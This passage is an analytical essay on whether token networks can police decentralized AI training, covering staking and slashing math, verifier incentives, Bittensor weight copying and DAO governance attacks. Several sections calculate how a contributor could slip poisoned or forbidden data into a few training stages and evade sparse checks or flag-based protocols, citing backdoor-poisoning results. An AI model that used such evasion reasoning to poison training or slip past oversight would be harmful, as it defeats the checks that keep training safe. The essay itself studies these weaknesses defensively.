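Zhao and colleagues prove that this works without any stake, provided the reward is slightly more than honest contributors need to take part and the verifier checks enough stages. The number of checks needed grows only logarithmically with the number of stages. If the reward is twice the training cost, nobody else is competing for it and a check always detects a false stage, their formula gives 16 checks for 1,000 stages and 30 for a million. For a run of $E$ passes through the data, verification's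 share of the computation is of order $(\log E)/E$. If cheats also forfeit a stake about the size of the reward, a fixed number of checks is enough for a run of any length, and the share falls to order $1/E$.

Zhao and colleagues tested the scheme on a gaming card with two small image classifiers, each trained in 1,000 stages, and set no penalty beyond the lost reward. Every attempt to fake a whole run failed, including attacks of the kind that had beaten proof-of-learning. When contributors did not compete for the reward, honest training paid best even if each verifier checked only one stage. With at least 10 checks, contributors lost money unless they trained at least 90% of the stages honestly. With 50 checks, each verifier needed 6.1% of the time that training took, or about 30% in total for the five verifiers that checked every run. The verifiers also had to download full sets of parameters,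 which Zhao and colleagues acknowledge is a problem for very large models.

### Could the scheme police dangerous training?

Zhao and colleagues also propose their scheme as "a decentralized surveillance measure of AI model training". They illustrate the danger with an attack on model training at the technology company ByteDance. Such an attacker isn't trying to save computation. ByteDance reportedly sought $1.1 million in damages from an intern.

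The risk of losing her reward would not deter Ines, a contributor, if someone paid her enough to add a forbidden virology paper to the training data. She trains all 1,000 stages and adds the paper to one of them. If the verifier checks 10 stages, she has a 1% chance of losing her 100-token reward, an average loss of one token, so an outside payment of two tokens would make it worthwhile. Requiring her to stake 1,000 tokens as well would raise the payment she needs to break even to only 11 tokens.

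The scheme's main attraction is that it needs little verification, but this makes the problem worse in long runs. Sixteen checks in 1,000 stages give a 1.6% chance of finding one bad stage, while 30 checks in a million give a 0.003% chance. If Ines can keep a benefit of 1,000 tokens, deterring her takes a stake of 62,400 tokens in the first case and more than 33 million in the second. The scheme can manage with so few checks because a contributor who wants to save work gains almost nothing from one false stage, but one may be enough for a saboteur.

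In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues recognise that some trainers have outside motives, but they leave a full treatment to later work. They prove that large-scale sabotage will probably fail. With 50 checks in 1,000 stages, a contributor with 185 false stages passes at most 1% of the time. By the same formula, a contributor with 12 false stages passes about 74% of the time. Twelve stages could easily hold the 250 poisoned documents that planted a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Zhao and colleagues suggest prioritising checks of stages that move the parameters unusually far, but this would probably miss training on a virology paper, as would the similar check in proof-of-learning.

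### Providers who stay for a long time

The condition above treats each job separately. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, August 2026) showed that this can understate the stake needed when a provider works under the same deposit for a long time. The paper analyzes inference (running a finished model to answer users' questions), not training. The provider can cheat by secretly running a smaller model than the customer paid for.

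Networks of this kind usually take only part of the stake for each offence. Suppose a provider has staked 500 tokens, the network audits it in 1% of rounds, and each detected fraud costs it 20% of its remaining stake. If cheating saves one token a round, the expected penalty initially equals the saving. After the first detection, the stake falls to 400 tokens and the expected penalty to 0.8 tokens a round. After five detections, the expected penalty is 0.33 tokens while cheating still saves one, so a provider that cheats all the time comes out ahead.

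Expelling providers whose stake gets too small hardly helps. If the minimum is a tenth of the original stake, expulsion requires 11 detections, which would take 1,100 rounds on average, or about three years at one round a day.

If $q$ is the chance of an audit, $a$ the fraction of the stake taken and $\delta$ roughly the chance that the provider is still in business in the next round, the stake has to satisfy at least

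$$qaS \ge s\left(1 + \frac{\delta qa}{1-\delta}\right)$$

In the example, the requirement rises from 500 tokens to 519 if $\delta$ is 0.95, about 600 if it is 0.99 and about 1,500 if it is 0.999. It grows without limit as providers stay longer.

Shang and colleagues applied this reasoning to the published settings of three inference services and calculated that constant cheating would earn 1.5% to 8.2% more than honesty. They did not observe anyone cheating this way. They assumed that $\delta$ lies between 0.92 and 0.98 for one-day rounds, but the exit rates they report, 0.5% to 1.5% a day, imply a $\delta$ of about 0.985 to 0.995. The real gap may therefore be larger than they calculated.

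Taking the whole stake at the first detection would close the gap, but an honest provider could then lose its entire stake to one mistaken audit. Shang and colleagues propose a gentler mechanism. The network audits a provider more often when its answers or response times look suspicious, and takes a larger fraction of the stake from providers with a bad record. It can also slash part of the stake for some time, such as 200 rounds, after a provider asks to withdraw.

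With these changes, the required stake stays bounded no matter how long providers stay. Consider settings like those of one existing service, with cheating that saves a quarter of the reward. When $\delta$ is 0.95, the ordinary rule requires a stake of 130 times the reward per round, and the new mechanism requires 120 times. When $\delta$ is 0.995, the ordinary rule requires 175 times and the new mechanism 100 times. The proof covers providers that cheat at a constant rate above a chosen minimum. In simulations with a starting penalty of 20%, the most profitable constant rate of cheating still gained about 3%. A starting penalty of 30% removed the gain.

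A contributor who leaves the data filter off in every round is much like these providers, since it saves the same amount each time while its stake shrinks. But the mechanism relies on warning signs. Shang and colleagues measured how clearly a substitute model's output differs from the promised model's, and an update containing one forbidden paper gives no comparable warning sign. They acknowledge that without such signs, the mechanism works no better than the ordinary rule.

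### Collecting the penalty in time

A stake does not deter someone who can withdraw it before the network takes it. Budish and colleagues study this problem for attacks on the blockchain itself, in which an attacker gets honest participants to accept conflicting records and can then spend the same coins twice. They ask when a protocol can make such an attack expensive for the attacker without harming honest participants. A collapse in the token's price would not meet this condition, because honest holders would lose money too.

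The answer depends on how reliably honest participants can communicate. If they may drop offline unpredictably, no protocol can give this guarantee against an attacker with half of the resources, because people who arrive later cannot tell which half was honest. If messages can be delayed for an unknown time, the guarantee already fails against an attacker with a third of the resources, who can sell before honest participants learn what happened. Slashing can work if honest stakeholders stay online, message delays have a known limit, and the attacker controls less than two-thirds of the stake.

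Even then, the network needs proof of guilt, which has to reach honest participants before the culprit cashes out, and those participants have to agree on account balances after slashing. For a training rule, a replay of committed records could supply the proof, at least for the stages it covers. The time limit is harder to meet. *Automated Penalty Institutions on Staked Blockchain Networks* (Alston, Bugge and Lehr, 2025) found withdrawal delays of 0 to 28 days on the networks it surveyed. Bittensor's holders can normally withdraw at once. A week's delay would be enough to replay one of Covenant-72B's 20-minute rounds, but a backdoor might stay hidden for months.

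Locking the stake for longer also costs honest contributors more. At 5% annual interest, tying up 19,000 tokens costs 73 tokens over 28 days and 950 over a year. An attacker who expects to get the stake back pays only that interest, so a large stake does little to deter attacks unless the network can confiscate it.

### Harm larger than the deposit

In accident law, *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) analyses people who cannot pay in full for the harm they cause. Somebody who owns $10,000 and might do $1 million of damage has only $10,000 to lose, so the threat of a lawsuit does not make them careful enough. A contributor to a token network is in a similar position, but the network can take only the tokens they have deposited, not their other property.

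Staking resembles a legal remedy analysed by Shavell (2005), under which people must hold a minimum of assets or liability insurance before they take up a risky activity. No contributor could deposit enough to match the harm from a model that could help someone start an epidemic. An insurer could cover more than the contributor owns and would have a reason to inspect the contributor's work, but it would need to know who the contributor was.

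Existing penalties are far smaller. Of 75 networks that take a percentage of the stake when a validator signs two conflicting blocks (double signing), 63 take between 4% and 6%, according to Alston and colleagues. For validators with the minimum stake, the penalty for double signing came to about $52 or less on three-fifths of the networks, although the highest was $375,600. These amounts may suit an offence that one validator can rarely turn into a successful attack, but they would not deter someone with an outside buyer for a dangerous model.

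Contributors have even less at risk if they can open a new address with a small stake. Suppose Ines has staked 10,000 tokens at her usual address and the network asks newcomers for 100. She can send the forbidden update from a new address and risk only the 100. The $S$ in the deterrence condition is therefore the smallest stake the network accepts, however much established contributors have deposited. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish wrongdoers who cannot be caught from those who cannot pay, two groups that scholars had often treated as one. Ines can be both, since the network can take the stake at one address without finding its owner.

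Alston and colleagues point out that even permanent expulsion is in effect temporary on such networks, because the operator can return under another name. Shang and colleagues' mechanism treats every newcomer as slightly suspect, so a new identity does not bring a clean record. A high entry deposit would help more, but it would also exclude honest people who own a good processor but can't afford the deposit.

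The stake can also lose value while it is deposited, as Bittensor's token did in April 2026. Suppose a token was worth one dollar when the network set its requirement of 19,000 tokens, and Ines's saving and outside payment are in dollars. If the token's price halves, the saving and payment are worth twice as many tokens, and the required stake rises to 38,100. The network would have to ask contributors for a second deposit just after they had lost half the value of the first. It could hold deposits in a dollar stablecoin instead, but then the stablecoin's issuer might be able to freeze them.

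### Slashing the innocent

The larger the penalty, the more an honest contributor loses when a check wrongly finds a violation. Suppose a network has rounds like Covenant-72B's and replays each contributor's work in 5% of them, and one replay in 1,000 results in a false alarm because of a rounding difference or a software fault. An honest contributor who takes part all year would face about 1,240 replays and have a 71% chance of at least one false alarm.

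If one replayed round in 10,000 contains a real violation, 100,000 replays will find at most 10 violations and raise about 100 false alarms. About ten of every eleven contributors slashed would therefore be innocent.

False alarms also weaken deterrence. If the network wrongly slashes an honest contributor with probability $f$ per job, honesty pays only when

$$(p-f)(R+S) \ge s + (1-p)B$$

because a contributor who may lose its stake anyway has less reason to behave. It must also be worth taking part at all, which requires $R - f(R+S) \ge c$. With a reward of 100, costs of 50 and a stake of 19,000, honest contributors lose money once $f$ exceeds 0.26%.

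The replays in this example stay well below that limit, with a 0.005% chance of a wrongful slashing per job. This costs an honest contributor about one token per job on average, although a contributor who is wrongly slashed loses 19,000 at once. Judging whether a review article breaks the virology rule would produce many more errors. If the network wrongly slashed honest contributors in one job out of 100, honest work would lose 141 tokens per job on average, and honest contributors would leave. A cheat with an outside benefit of 1,000 tokens and a 5% chance of detection would still make a profit of 50 tokens, and so would stay.

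Blockchains have this problem even with simple offences. Alston and colleagues note that a software fault or human error can make a validator sign two blocks, which looks the same as an attack. Penalties for going offline, which is usually an accident, are much lower, at no more than 0.25% of the stake on 65 of 79 networks. Ethereum also raises its penalty when many validators offend at about the same time, since one offence can do little damage but a cluster may be a coordinated attack. That makes sense for protecting a ledger, but it would be lenient towards Ines, whose single forbidden paper would look like an isolated mistake.

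The survey describes one exception to automatic punishment, a network called Q, where approved participants can propose a slashing and decide its size. Many of these participants have revealed their real names. A rule that depends on what a text means would probably need similar human judgement, and contributors would have to trust the people judging with their deposits.

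## What keeps the checkers honest?

A penalty deters a contributor only if somebody checks the work and truthfully reports the result. Token networks usually leave this to validators, who also want to make money. They may skip the checks, copy one another's verdicts or sell their own.

### Why checkers stop checking

Suppose it costs a validator 1 token to check one contributor's round, the network pays a bounty of 50 tokens for each violation found, and 1% of rounds contain a violation. Checking 100 rounds costs 100 tokens and earns one bounty on average, so the validator loses half a token per round and would do better to approve everything without checking. Once contributors notice that nobody is checking, more of them cheat. When the cheating rate passes 2%, checking becomes profitable again and validators resume, until the rate falls back below 2% and they stop.

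If $\epsilon$ is the cheating rate, $B$ the bounty and $c$ the cost of a check, checking pays only when

$$\epsilon B \ge c$$

Raising the bounty to 500 tokens lowers the break-even cheating rate to 0.2%, but no finite bounty lowers it to zero.

*Demystifying Incentives in the Consensus Computer* (Luu, Teutsch and colleagues, 2015) named this problem the verifier's dilemma. Miners, who added blocks to Ethereum at the time, earned nothing for checking each other's blocks and, while checking, fell behind in the race to produce the next one. Bitcoin had the same problem in July 2015, when its chain temporarily split because many miners were building on blocks they had not verified. Wilcox (2015) pointed out a week later that if all the other miners verify, the one who doesn't has an advantage over them.

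Zhao and colleagues, whose incentive-security scheme relies on random checks, prove that if checkers report only "pass" or "fail", no payment rule can make honest checking the most profitable choice when all contributors and other checkers are honest. In that case, an honest check always ends in "pass", so a checker who reports "pass" without looking receives the same payment and saves the cost of checking.

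Checkers may also do only part of the work. Zhao and colleagues calculated what a checker would earn if the network asked for checks of 50 stages and paid twice what they cost. Even when a substantial share of contributors cheated, a checker could earn the most by checking only 20 to 30 stages, because that was usually enough to reach the right verdict.

### Planting errors for checkers to find

One remedy is to plant wrong answers so that checkers always have something to find. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) describes TrueBit, a system that does this when it runs large computations for Ethereum. Whoever does a computation commits to both a correct and an incorrect answer, and random numbers then determine which one to submit. About one task in 1,000 gets the incorrect answer, and a checker who reports it wins a jackpot. Checkers cannot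 tell in advance which tasks these are, so they have a reason to check every task.

If a check costs 1 token, the jackpot must be worth at least 1,000 tokens to pay for 1,000 checks. Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate that customers would pay a tax of 5 to 50 times the cost of the computation. They call the attraction of these jackpots TrueBit's "Achilles' heel", because people will look for ways to win them without checking anything.

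TrueBit reduces the jackpot as more people claim it, to stop one person from collecting it many times under different names. If $k$ checkers report the same error, each receives the full jackpot divided by $2^{k-1}$. But a saboteur can exploit this rule by checking tasks honestly until she finds a planted error, then reporting it under 100 names, which leaves almost nothing for anyone. The other checkers leave because they think the work no longer pays, and she then submits the false result she wanted the network to accept.

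Teutsch and Reitwießner's defence is to have checkers pick tasks at random, regardless of what happened to earlier jackpots. With an average of five honest checkers per task, the chance that nobody checks a given task is about 0.7%. Teutsch and Reitwießner concede that no penalty will deter every such attacker, because the network can't measure what a false result is worth to someone outside it.

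Planted errors are a bigger problem in training because every later step builds on the error. Zhao and colleagues' *capture-the-flag* protocol plants harmless variations instead. In most stages, the contributor trains on the data in the usual random order. In a secretly chosen share of stages, she uses one of two alternative orders, called flags, and commits to a list of the flags. All three orders are equally good for the model, but they produce different parameters. A checker can identify a flag only by rerunning the stage.

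Suppose a rerun costs 1 token, a fifth of the stages carry flags, and the network pays 12 tokens for each flag that a checker identifies. An honest checker earns an average of 2.4 tokens per stage and spends 1.2, because each flagged stage needs a second rerun. A wrong report costs the checker 24 tokens. A checker who calls every stage ordinary without looking is wrong a fifth of the time and loses an average of 4.8 tokens per stage.

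Five checkers rerun the same stages, and the network counts a report as right if at least three of them agree on it. The protocol therefore needs a majority of the checkers to be honest. This example also requires that fewer than about 3.6% of contributors cheat, according to Zhao and colleagues' formula.

Flags also give cheats a way to avoid detection. Ines can train a stage on a forbidden paper and list it as one of the flags. A checker finds that the ordinary order doesn't reproduce her result, then tries one of the two alternatives, which fails too. Cheating is too rare to justify a third rerun, so he reports the other alternative without trying it. His report is effectively a coin toss, so Ines's false stage escapes half the time even with five honest checkers. If two of the five are working with her, it escapes seven times in eight. When 10 stages out of 1,000 are checked, the chance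 of catching her one false stage falls from 1% to 0.5% with honest checkers, and to about 0.1% with two accomplices.

### Paying checkers by comparing their reports

*Peer prediction* pays people according to how their reports relate to one another, so payments can be set without knowing which reports are true. *It Takes Two* (Zhao, Chen and Zhou, 2024) combines peer prediction with flags for two checkers. In the paper's example, half the stages carry flags, and each checker independently reruns a random half of the stages. The table shows what a checker receives for each pair of reports, in units of the cost of one rerun.

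| Checker's report | Other reports nothing unusual | Other reports flag 1 | Other reports flag 2 | Other reports cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | +2.10 | −7.16 | −7.16 | −1.08 |
| Flag 1 | −1.54 | +6.47 | −4.46 | −1.24 |
| Flag 2 | −1.54 | −4.46 | +6.47 | −1.24 |
| Cheating | −2.20 | +5.80 | +5.80 | +7.40 |

The payments reward honest work because checking a stage helps a checker predict the other checker's likely report. The other checker reports nothing unusual 75% of the time. A lazy checker who always reports nothing unusual gains 2.10 when the two reports match and loses 7.16 when they don't, for an average loss of 0.22. A checker who follows the protocol and finds nothing has some evidence that the stage carries no flag, which raises the chance that the other checker also found nothing to 83%. He therefore earns 0.55 on average, or 0.22 after subtracting the average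 cost of his work.

This avoids the dilemma because honest checking pays even if nobody cheats. It stops working if more than 4.5% of contributors cheat, although the network could recalculate the payments for a higher rate if it could estimate that rate.

The proof assumes that the other checker is honest. If the two agree to report flag 1 for every stage, each collects 6.47 per stage without doing any work. On a permissionless network, one person may control both checkers. Zhao, Chen and Zhou leave collusion and groups of three or more checkers to later work.

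### Yuma consensus and the copying of scores

Bittensor rewards agreement more simply: it pays validators less when their scores differ from the others'. Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* describes the formula.

For each contributor, the chain finds the highest score that validators with more than half of the stake support. This is the consensus score, $\bar{w}$. If validator $j$ gave a score of $w_j$, the chain reduces anything above the consensus to the consensus:

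$$\hat{w}_j = \min(w_j, \bar{w})$$

The contributor's reward depends on the stake-weighted total of these clipped scores. Clipping prevents a minority of validators from raising a friend's reward with inflated scores.

Each validator then receives a share of the validator rewards linked to that contributor. If $S_j$ is the validator's stake, the share is

$$b_j = \frac{S_j \hat{w}_j}{\sum_k S_k \hat{w}_k}$$

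*Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), a working paper from Opentensor, which developed the network, adds that the chain smooths these shares over time. Suppose three validators score Ines, and the second suspects that she left her filter off.

| Validator | Stake | Score for Ines | Clipped score | Share of rewards linked to Ines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 52% |
| Second | 35% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 15% |
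| Third | 25% | 0.60 | 0.30 | 33% |

The first and third validators together hold 65% of the stake and both gave Ines at least 0.30, so the consensus is 0.30. The second validator would have received 35% of these rewards if he had also given her 0.30. A validator's scores must add up to 1, so he gave the 0.20 he withheld from Ines to other contributors, but the chain also clips any part of those scores that exceeds the consensus. If he is right about Ines and the others haven't noticed, he loses money by scoring her accurately.

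Validators therefore earn the most in any one round by submitting the consensus score, as Opentensor proves under simplifying assumptions. They can find it without examining any contributor's work, because the chain publishes everyone's scores. Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem* describes how large validators waited for the scores to appear, calculated the stake-weighted median and submitted it as their own. Honest validators disagree a little, so the copiers matched the consensus better than any of them could and earned more per token staked.

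Copying also helps new validators quickly show the good returns they need to attract stake from token holders, according to Taostats' *Weight Copying*. Some subnets have started to deny copiers access to their data.

*Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) analyzed daily records from 64 subnets between March 2023 and February 2025. Validators' rewards correlated at about 0.5 with their agreement with the consensus, and at 0.80 to 0.95 with their stake. Neither figure measures whether the validators' scores were accurate. Bittensor has changed its reward system since then, so today's figures may differ.

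### Hiding the scores until they are out of date

Bittensor counters copying with a scheme it calls *commit reveal*. Validators submit encrypted scores, and the chain decrypts them only after a set delay, so copiers have only old scores to work from. If the contributors' performance has changed in the meantime, the copied scores are far from the new consensus and earn the copiers little.

Opentensor simulated this with about two days of real scores from 30 subnets. It gave an artificial validator 5% of the stake and had it always copy the latest published consensus. On five subnets, a delay of 72 minutes was enough to push the copier's return below that of the median validator. On 15 others, the delay had to be between about four and 23 hours. On the remaining ten, the copier's return never fell below the median, even with delays of about a day.

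A copier may keep copying even if it earns less than the median. It could instead stop validating and back an honest validator with its tokens. Validators keep a commission, 18% by default, on their backers' rewards, so the copier would then earn 82% of the median return. Copying returned more than that on all 30 subnets.

In earlier versions, validators had to reveal their own scores, so they could look at the others' first and stay silent if revealing theirs would have cost them money. In the current version, the chain encrypts the scores with a time lock and an outside network called Drand publishes the key on schedule, so validators can no longer withhold their scores after seeing the others'. Bittensor's *Commit Reveal* stated in August 2026 that the feature was still off by default and that each subnet's owner had to enable it.

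TAO Daily's *TrustedStake Pledges to Fight Weight Copying* quotes a staking company as saying that copiers' advantage in returns is now negligible, partly because of newer protocol versions. The company has an interest in that conclusion because it sells a service that steers customers' tokens away from copiers. However, Bittensor warned in August 2026 that if contributors' rankings hardly change, old scores remain accurate and "nothing can prevent weight copying".

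This limitation is especially serious for a safety rule. If contributors comply in 99% of rounds, a validator can copy yesterday's "compliant" score for everybody and be right 99% of the time. Delayed disclosure works best when scores keep changing, as they might when contributors compete to improve a model, so it would work poorly for detecting a rare violation such as Ines's virology paper.

### When the checkers disagree about meaning

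In the cases so far, checkers could have found the right answer by doing the work. But rerunning a training stage doesn't show whether a review article is hazardous, and honest readers may disagree about whether it is.

A common way to settle such disputes on a blockchain is a token vote. Holders vote on a statement, and those in the majority receive a reward, sometimes paid for by the minority. The reward depends only on agreement, but the idea is that people who can't confer will each vote for the truth because they expect others to do the same.

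Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, showed in *The P + epsilon Attack* (2015) how somebody could corrupt such a vote without paying anything. Suppose 101 holders are voting on whether the article is hazardous, and each member of the majority receives 10 tokens. Ines's customer promises 11 tokens to anyone who votes "harmless", payable only if the majority votes "hazardous". He puts the tokens in a smart contract so that voters can trust the promise.

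| A holder's vote | Most others vote "hazardous" | Most others vote "harmless" |
|---|---|---|
| "Hazardous" | 10 | 0 |
| "Harmless" | 11 | 10 |

Voting "harmless" pays each holder more, whatever the others do. If every holder votes for the higher payment, "harmless" wins and the customer owes nothing. He only has to lock up 550 tokens during the vote, enough to pay the largest possible minority of 50 holders. The attack fails if enough holders value honesty over one extra token, or if they find a way to coordinate against him.

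A dispute in March 2025 showed that such a vote can go wrong even without a proven bribe. Bettors on the website Polymarket had traded about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with US President Donald Trump before April. Polymarket leaves disputed outcomes to holders of a token called UMA, who lose a small part of their stake if they vote with the minority. The holders decided on "yes", although the two countries did not sign a deal until 30 April.

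Critics called the vote an attack. One security researcher alleged that a single large holder had cast 5 million tokens from three accounts, about a quarter of the vote. Polymarket acknowledged that the result contradicted its clarification of the rules, but refused refunds because it did not consider this a market failure. The commentator Tenadome denied that anyone had attacked the vote, and said the large holders who vote in every dispute had ignored the clarification to collect their rewards and avoid the penalty.

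Both explanations are a problem for enforcing a safety rule. If the first is right, one wealthy holder had enough influence to swing the result. If the second is right, voters followed the expected majority for the same reason that Bittensor's validators copy scores.

In August 2025, UMA's token holders voted to let only listed addresses, initially 37, propose outcomes for Polymarket. The change was meant to reduce poor proposals that led to disputes. Anyone could still dispute a proposal, and token holders still had the final vote.

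### Forking the token

EigenLayer proposed a different protection in 2024 for its EIGEN token. It is meant for *intersubjective* faults, EigenLayer's term for faults that observers can agree on but no program can prove, such as the false bitcoin price described earlier.

If validators with 60% of the stake declare an obviously forbidden paper harmless, they would also win any vote on whether to punish them. Under EigenLayer's proposal, a challenger can put up a bond and create a copy of the token in which the guilty validators' holdings no longer exist. Users, exchanges and applications then choose which version to accept. If nearly all of them choose the new one, the old tokens become worthless and the majority loses its stake despite controlling the vote.

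This works only if outsiders mostly agree. They would probably agree about a paper that describes the forbidden experiment in full. For the disputed review article, some would keep the old token and others would take the new one, and both groups might lose money. Outsiders also have to see the evidence. To convince thousands of token holders that Ines's file is dangerous, the challenger might have to publish the text the filter was meant to keep from people. Creating a new token is also far too disruptive for routine disputes over individual files.

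### Which safety rules produce objective faults?

A network can avoid some arguments about meaning by naming a program whose output settles them. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this with an AI model as the judge. Its software makes the language model give exactly the same output every time on a particular type of chip. If somebody disputes a verdict, a committee reruns the model, and the operator loses stake if the output differs. The system assumes that honest members hold at least two-thirds of the committee's stake, and somebody still has to file the dispute.

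Such a rerun proves that the chosen model classified the review article as hazardous, but not that the classification was correct. The network's members would still have to choose the model and the question. They could disagree about both, but they could have that argument once, before training, when nobody's deposit depends on the answer.

Breaches of the data rule are the easiest to define as objective faults. If the network issues the training files, validators can check each batch against its published fingerprint. If contributors filter their own files with an agreed program, anyone with the files can rerun it. The rule needs human judgement only if it defines a forbidden category of text in words. The network could then keep validators reading by planting documents whose status it already knows. Opentensor suggests similar occasional tests, with larger penalties for failure when the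 tests are rarer. Planted documents would catch a validator who approves everything, but they couldn't settle the dispute over the article.

Breaking an evaluation rule can also be an objective fault if the test is multiple-choice and its questions become public afterwards. Grading conversations and deciding whether the test covers the right dangers still take judgement.

The rule against flagged jobs requires the most judgement. A validator can prove that a contributor accepted a job on a published list, but for any other job the validator has to judge what the customer intends, as with the bank and the fraudster who submit the same emails.

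Networks could therefore reserve slashing for mismatched fingerprints and similar faults, and use reversible penalties, such as freezing a payment, when a verdict depends on meaning. A frozen payment would still give Ines a reason to avoid doubtful files, and the network could release it if a later review found the article harmless.

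## Who can change or suspend the safety rule?

A network can settle many disputes with a program named in advance, but whoever chooses that program can later replace it or switch it off. On many blockchains, token holders vote on such decisions. On others, a few people hold keys that let them change the code directly.

Token holders run a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) by voting through smart contracts. Usually one token is one vote, and the contract carries out a proposal once enough votes support it. *SoK: Attacks on DAOs* (Feichtinger, Fritsch et al., 2024) examines 28 attacks and other incidents. In half of them, somebody used a large block of tokens. Security audits rarely consider this risk because they look mostly for mistakes in the code.

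### Four votes that went wrong

Steem is the blockchain behind the blogging site Steemit. Its users elect 20 "witnesses", who add blocks and decide which software the chain runs. Each user can vote for up to 30 candidates, according to *Comparison of Decentralization in DPoS and PoW Blockchains* (2020). Each vote carries the user's full stake, so whoever controls the most tokens can fill all 20 seats.

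In February 2020, the entrepreneur Justin Sun bought the company that ran Steemit, along with its large reserve of tokens. The witnesses feared he would vote with the reserve, so they installed software that froze it. On 2 March, the exchanges Binance, Huobi and Poloniex staked their customers' tokens and voted for Sun's candidates, who took all 20 seats and lifted the freeze. Binance's chief executive said the company had thought it was approving a routine upgrade, and Binance and Huobi withdrew their votes. On 20 March, many users left for Hive, a fork that copied people's balances but left out the company's reserve.

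Steem already had a vote lock, a rule that people can vote only with tokens they have staked, or locked up. Steem released staked tokens in 13 weekly instalments. The lock did not deter the exchanges, because the tokens they staked belonged to their customers.

Beanstalk, which issued a token meant to stay at one dollar, lost control to someone who held the necessary votes for only a moment. In April 2022, an attacker filed a proposal that claimed to donate money to Ukraine. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) explains that the proposal pointed to a contract the attacker had not yet put on the blockchain, so nobody could read the code. Beanstalk's emergency procedure let a two-thirds majority carry out a proposal immediately once it had been public for 24 hours.

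On 17 April, when the 24 hours were over, the attacker took out a *flash loan* of about $1 billion. A flash loan needs no collateral because the chain cancels the whole transaction unless the borrower repays within it. In that one transaction, the attacker used the loan to get about 80% of the votes, passed the proposal, took the money and repaid the lender. Feichtinger and colleagues put the damage at about $182 million and the attacker's profit at about $76 million. Beanstalk afterwards put a *multisig* in charge, a wallet that requires several people to sign each transaction.

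An attacker took control of Tornado Cash through a proposal that its voters had approved. The attacker bought some of its tokens and submitted what looked like a copy of a proposal the voters had accepted before, but with an extra instruction that allowed the approved code to be replaced. On 20 May 2023, after the vote, the attacker swapped in code that gave them 1.2 million votes, against about 700,000 genuine ones. The attacker withdrew tokens that voters had locked up, then proposed restoring the old system, and the holders had control again within a week.

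On 28 July 2024, a group led by a large tokenholder known as Humpy won a vote at Compound, a lending service, to move 499,000 of Compound's own tokens, worth about $24 million, into a vault that the group controlled. The vote followed all of Compound's rules, and the proposal passed by 682,191 votes to 633,636 after earlier attempts had failed. The winning votes represented less than 7% of Compound's 10 million tokens, even though turnout was more than twice what Feichtinger and colleagues had measured there. Compound waits two days before carrying out a decision, and during that time Humpy agreed to withdraw the proposal in return for a plan to share revenue with people who stake their tokens.

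### Which defences would have helped

| Case | Source of the votes | Defence | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steem | Customers' deposits | Barring exchanges from voting | Deposits at addresses nobody has linked to an exchange |
| Beanstalk | A loan lasting one transaction | Counting tokens held before the vote opened | A longer loan against collateral |
| Tornado Cash | Honest voters, deceived about the code | Voting on a fingerprint of the final code | Harmful code that nobody reads |
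| Compound | A large holder and a low turnout | A delay, with somebody able to veto | A veto-holder who agrees with the attacker |

A delay helps only if it comes at the right point. Beanstalk had a delay, but it counted votes at execution, after the loan had arrived. Counting holdings from the day before would have made the flash loan useless. An ordinary loan could still have worked, but it would have required collateral. In early 2022, Sun apparently borrowed a large number of voting tokens in MakerDAO, another lending service, and returned them without voting after people noticed.

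Somebody also has to watch for harmful proposals. In 2023, an attacker filed more than 20 meaningless proposals over two months to test whether voters in a project called Synthetify were paying attention. Nobody else voted on any of them, so the attacker hid a theft in the next one.

Vote locks work best against people who plan to sell immediately. The first attacker on the project Indexed Finance bought tokens, filed a proposal, voted and sold the tokens within ten hours. A lock of some months would have left that attacker holding tokens whose price the attack had ruined. Locks are weaker against a patient holder. *The Vulnerable Nature of Decentralized Governance in DeFi* (2023) tracked the locked voting tokens of a holder called Humpy at Balancer, a trading service. Humpy was using a pool there to collect rewards, and other holders had to vote to shut it down. Humpy could wait out a lock,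 and so could a customer who wanted a network to drop its virology filter.

### How few people decide

Low turnout and large holdings are normal in DAOs. Feichtinger and colleagues found that only about 5% of all tokens were used in an average vote across the 26 DAOs they measured. If a network had 100 million tokens and the same turnout, someone who bought 5.1 million could outvote everyone who usually votes, unless others noticed in time.

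Most of the votes that do count belong to *delegates*, who vote on behalf of holders who would rather not follow every proposal. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026) examines 52 DAOs with data on delegates. In the median DAO, the largest delegate controlled about 42% of the delegated votes, and the ten largest controlled about 98%. Many DAOs require a minimum number of votes, called a quorum, before a decision counts. Among the 38 where the quorum was known and within reach, about two-thirds had a delegate who could meet it alone. Madhwal and colleagues caution that this concentration of power does not prove that anyone has abused it.

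Delegates may also be cheaper to bribe than owners. Suppose a delegate has 2 million votes but owns only 10,000 tokens, and dropping the filter would cut the token's price by 10%. She would lose the value of 1,000 tokens, while the people who lent her their votes would lose the value of 200,000. As Feichtinger and colleagues point out, her main reason to refuse is her reputation, because most large delegates are publicly known. Vote buyers may also be able to bypass delegates through Paladin Lending, a service that lets holders rent out their votes while keeping their tokens, though in 2024 it had too few tokens on offer for an attack that relied on it alone.

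Some of the concentration of voting power comes from defences against attackers. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examines the code of 48 large DAOs. In 32 of the 36 that require registration before voting, holders had registered less than half of the eligible tokens. In 15 DAOs, registering means locking the tokens for a set period. Holders who may need their money stay out, which leaves a larger share of the votes to those who can spare it. A network that adopts vote locks to keep out quick attackers therefore leaves control of its safety rule to fewer people.

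It is also uncertain whether exchanges will vote. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) notes that they hold large amounts of DAO tokens and could vote with them, but have not done so. Steem shows that exchanges can start voting within an afternoon.

### Bittensor's three keys

Bittensor, by contrast, has "no on-chain voting today", according to its *Governance* document. Changes to the chain's code go through an all-powerful account called sudo, which belongs to three keyholders known as the Triumvirate, and two of the three must sign. Bittensor's development roadmap describes them as trusted developers whom the Opentensor Foundation appointed early in the network's history.

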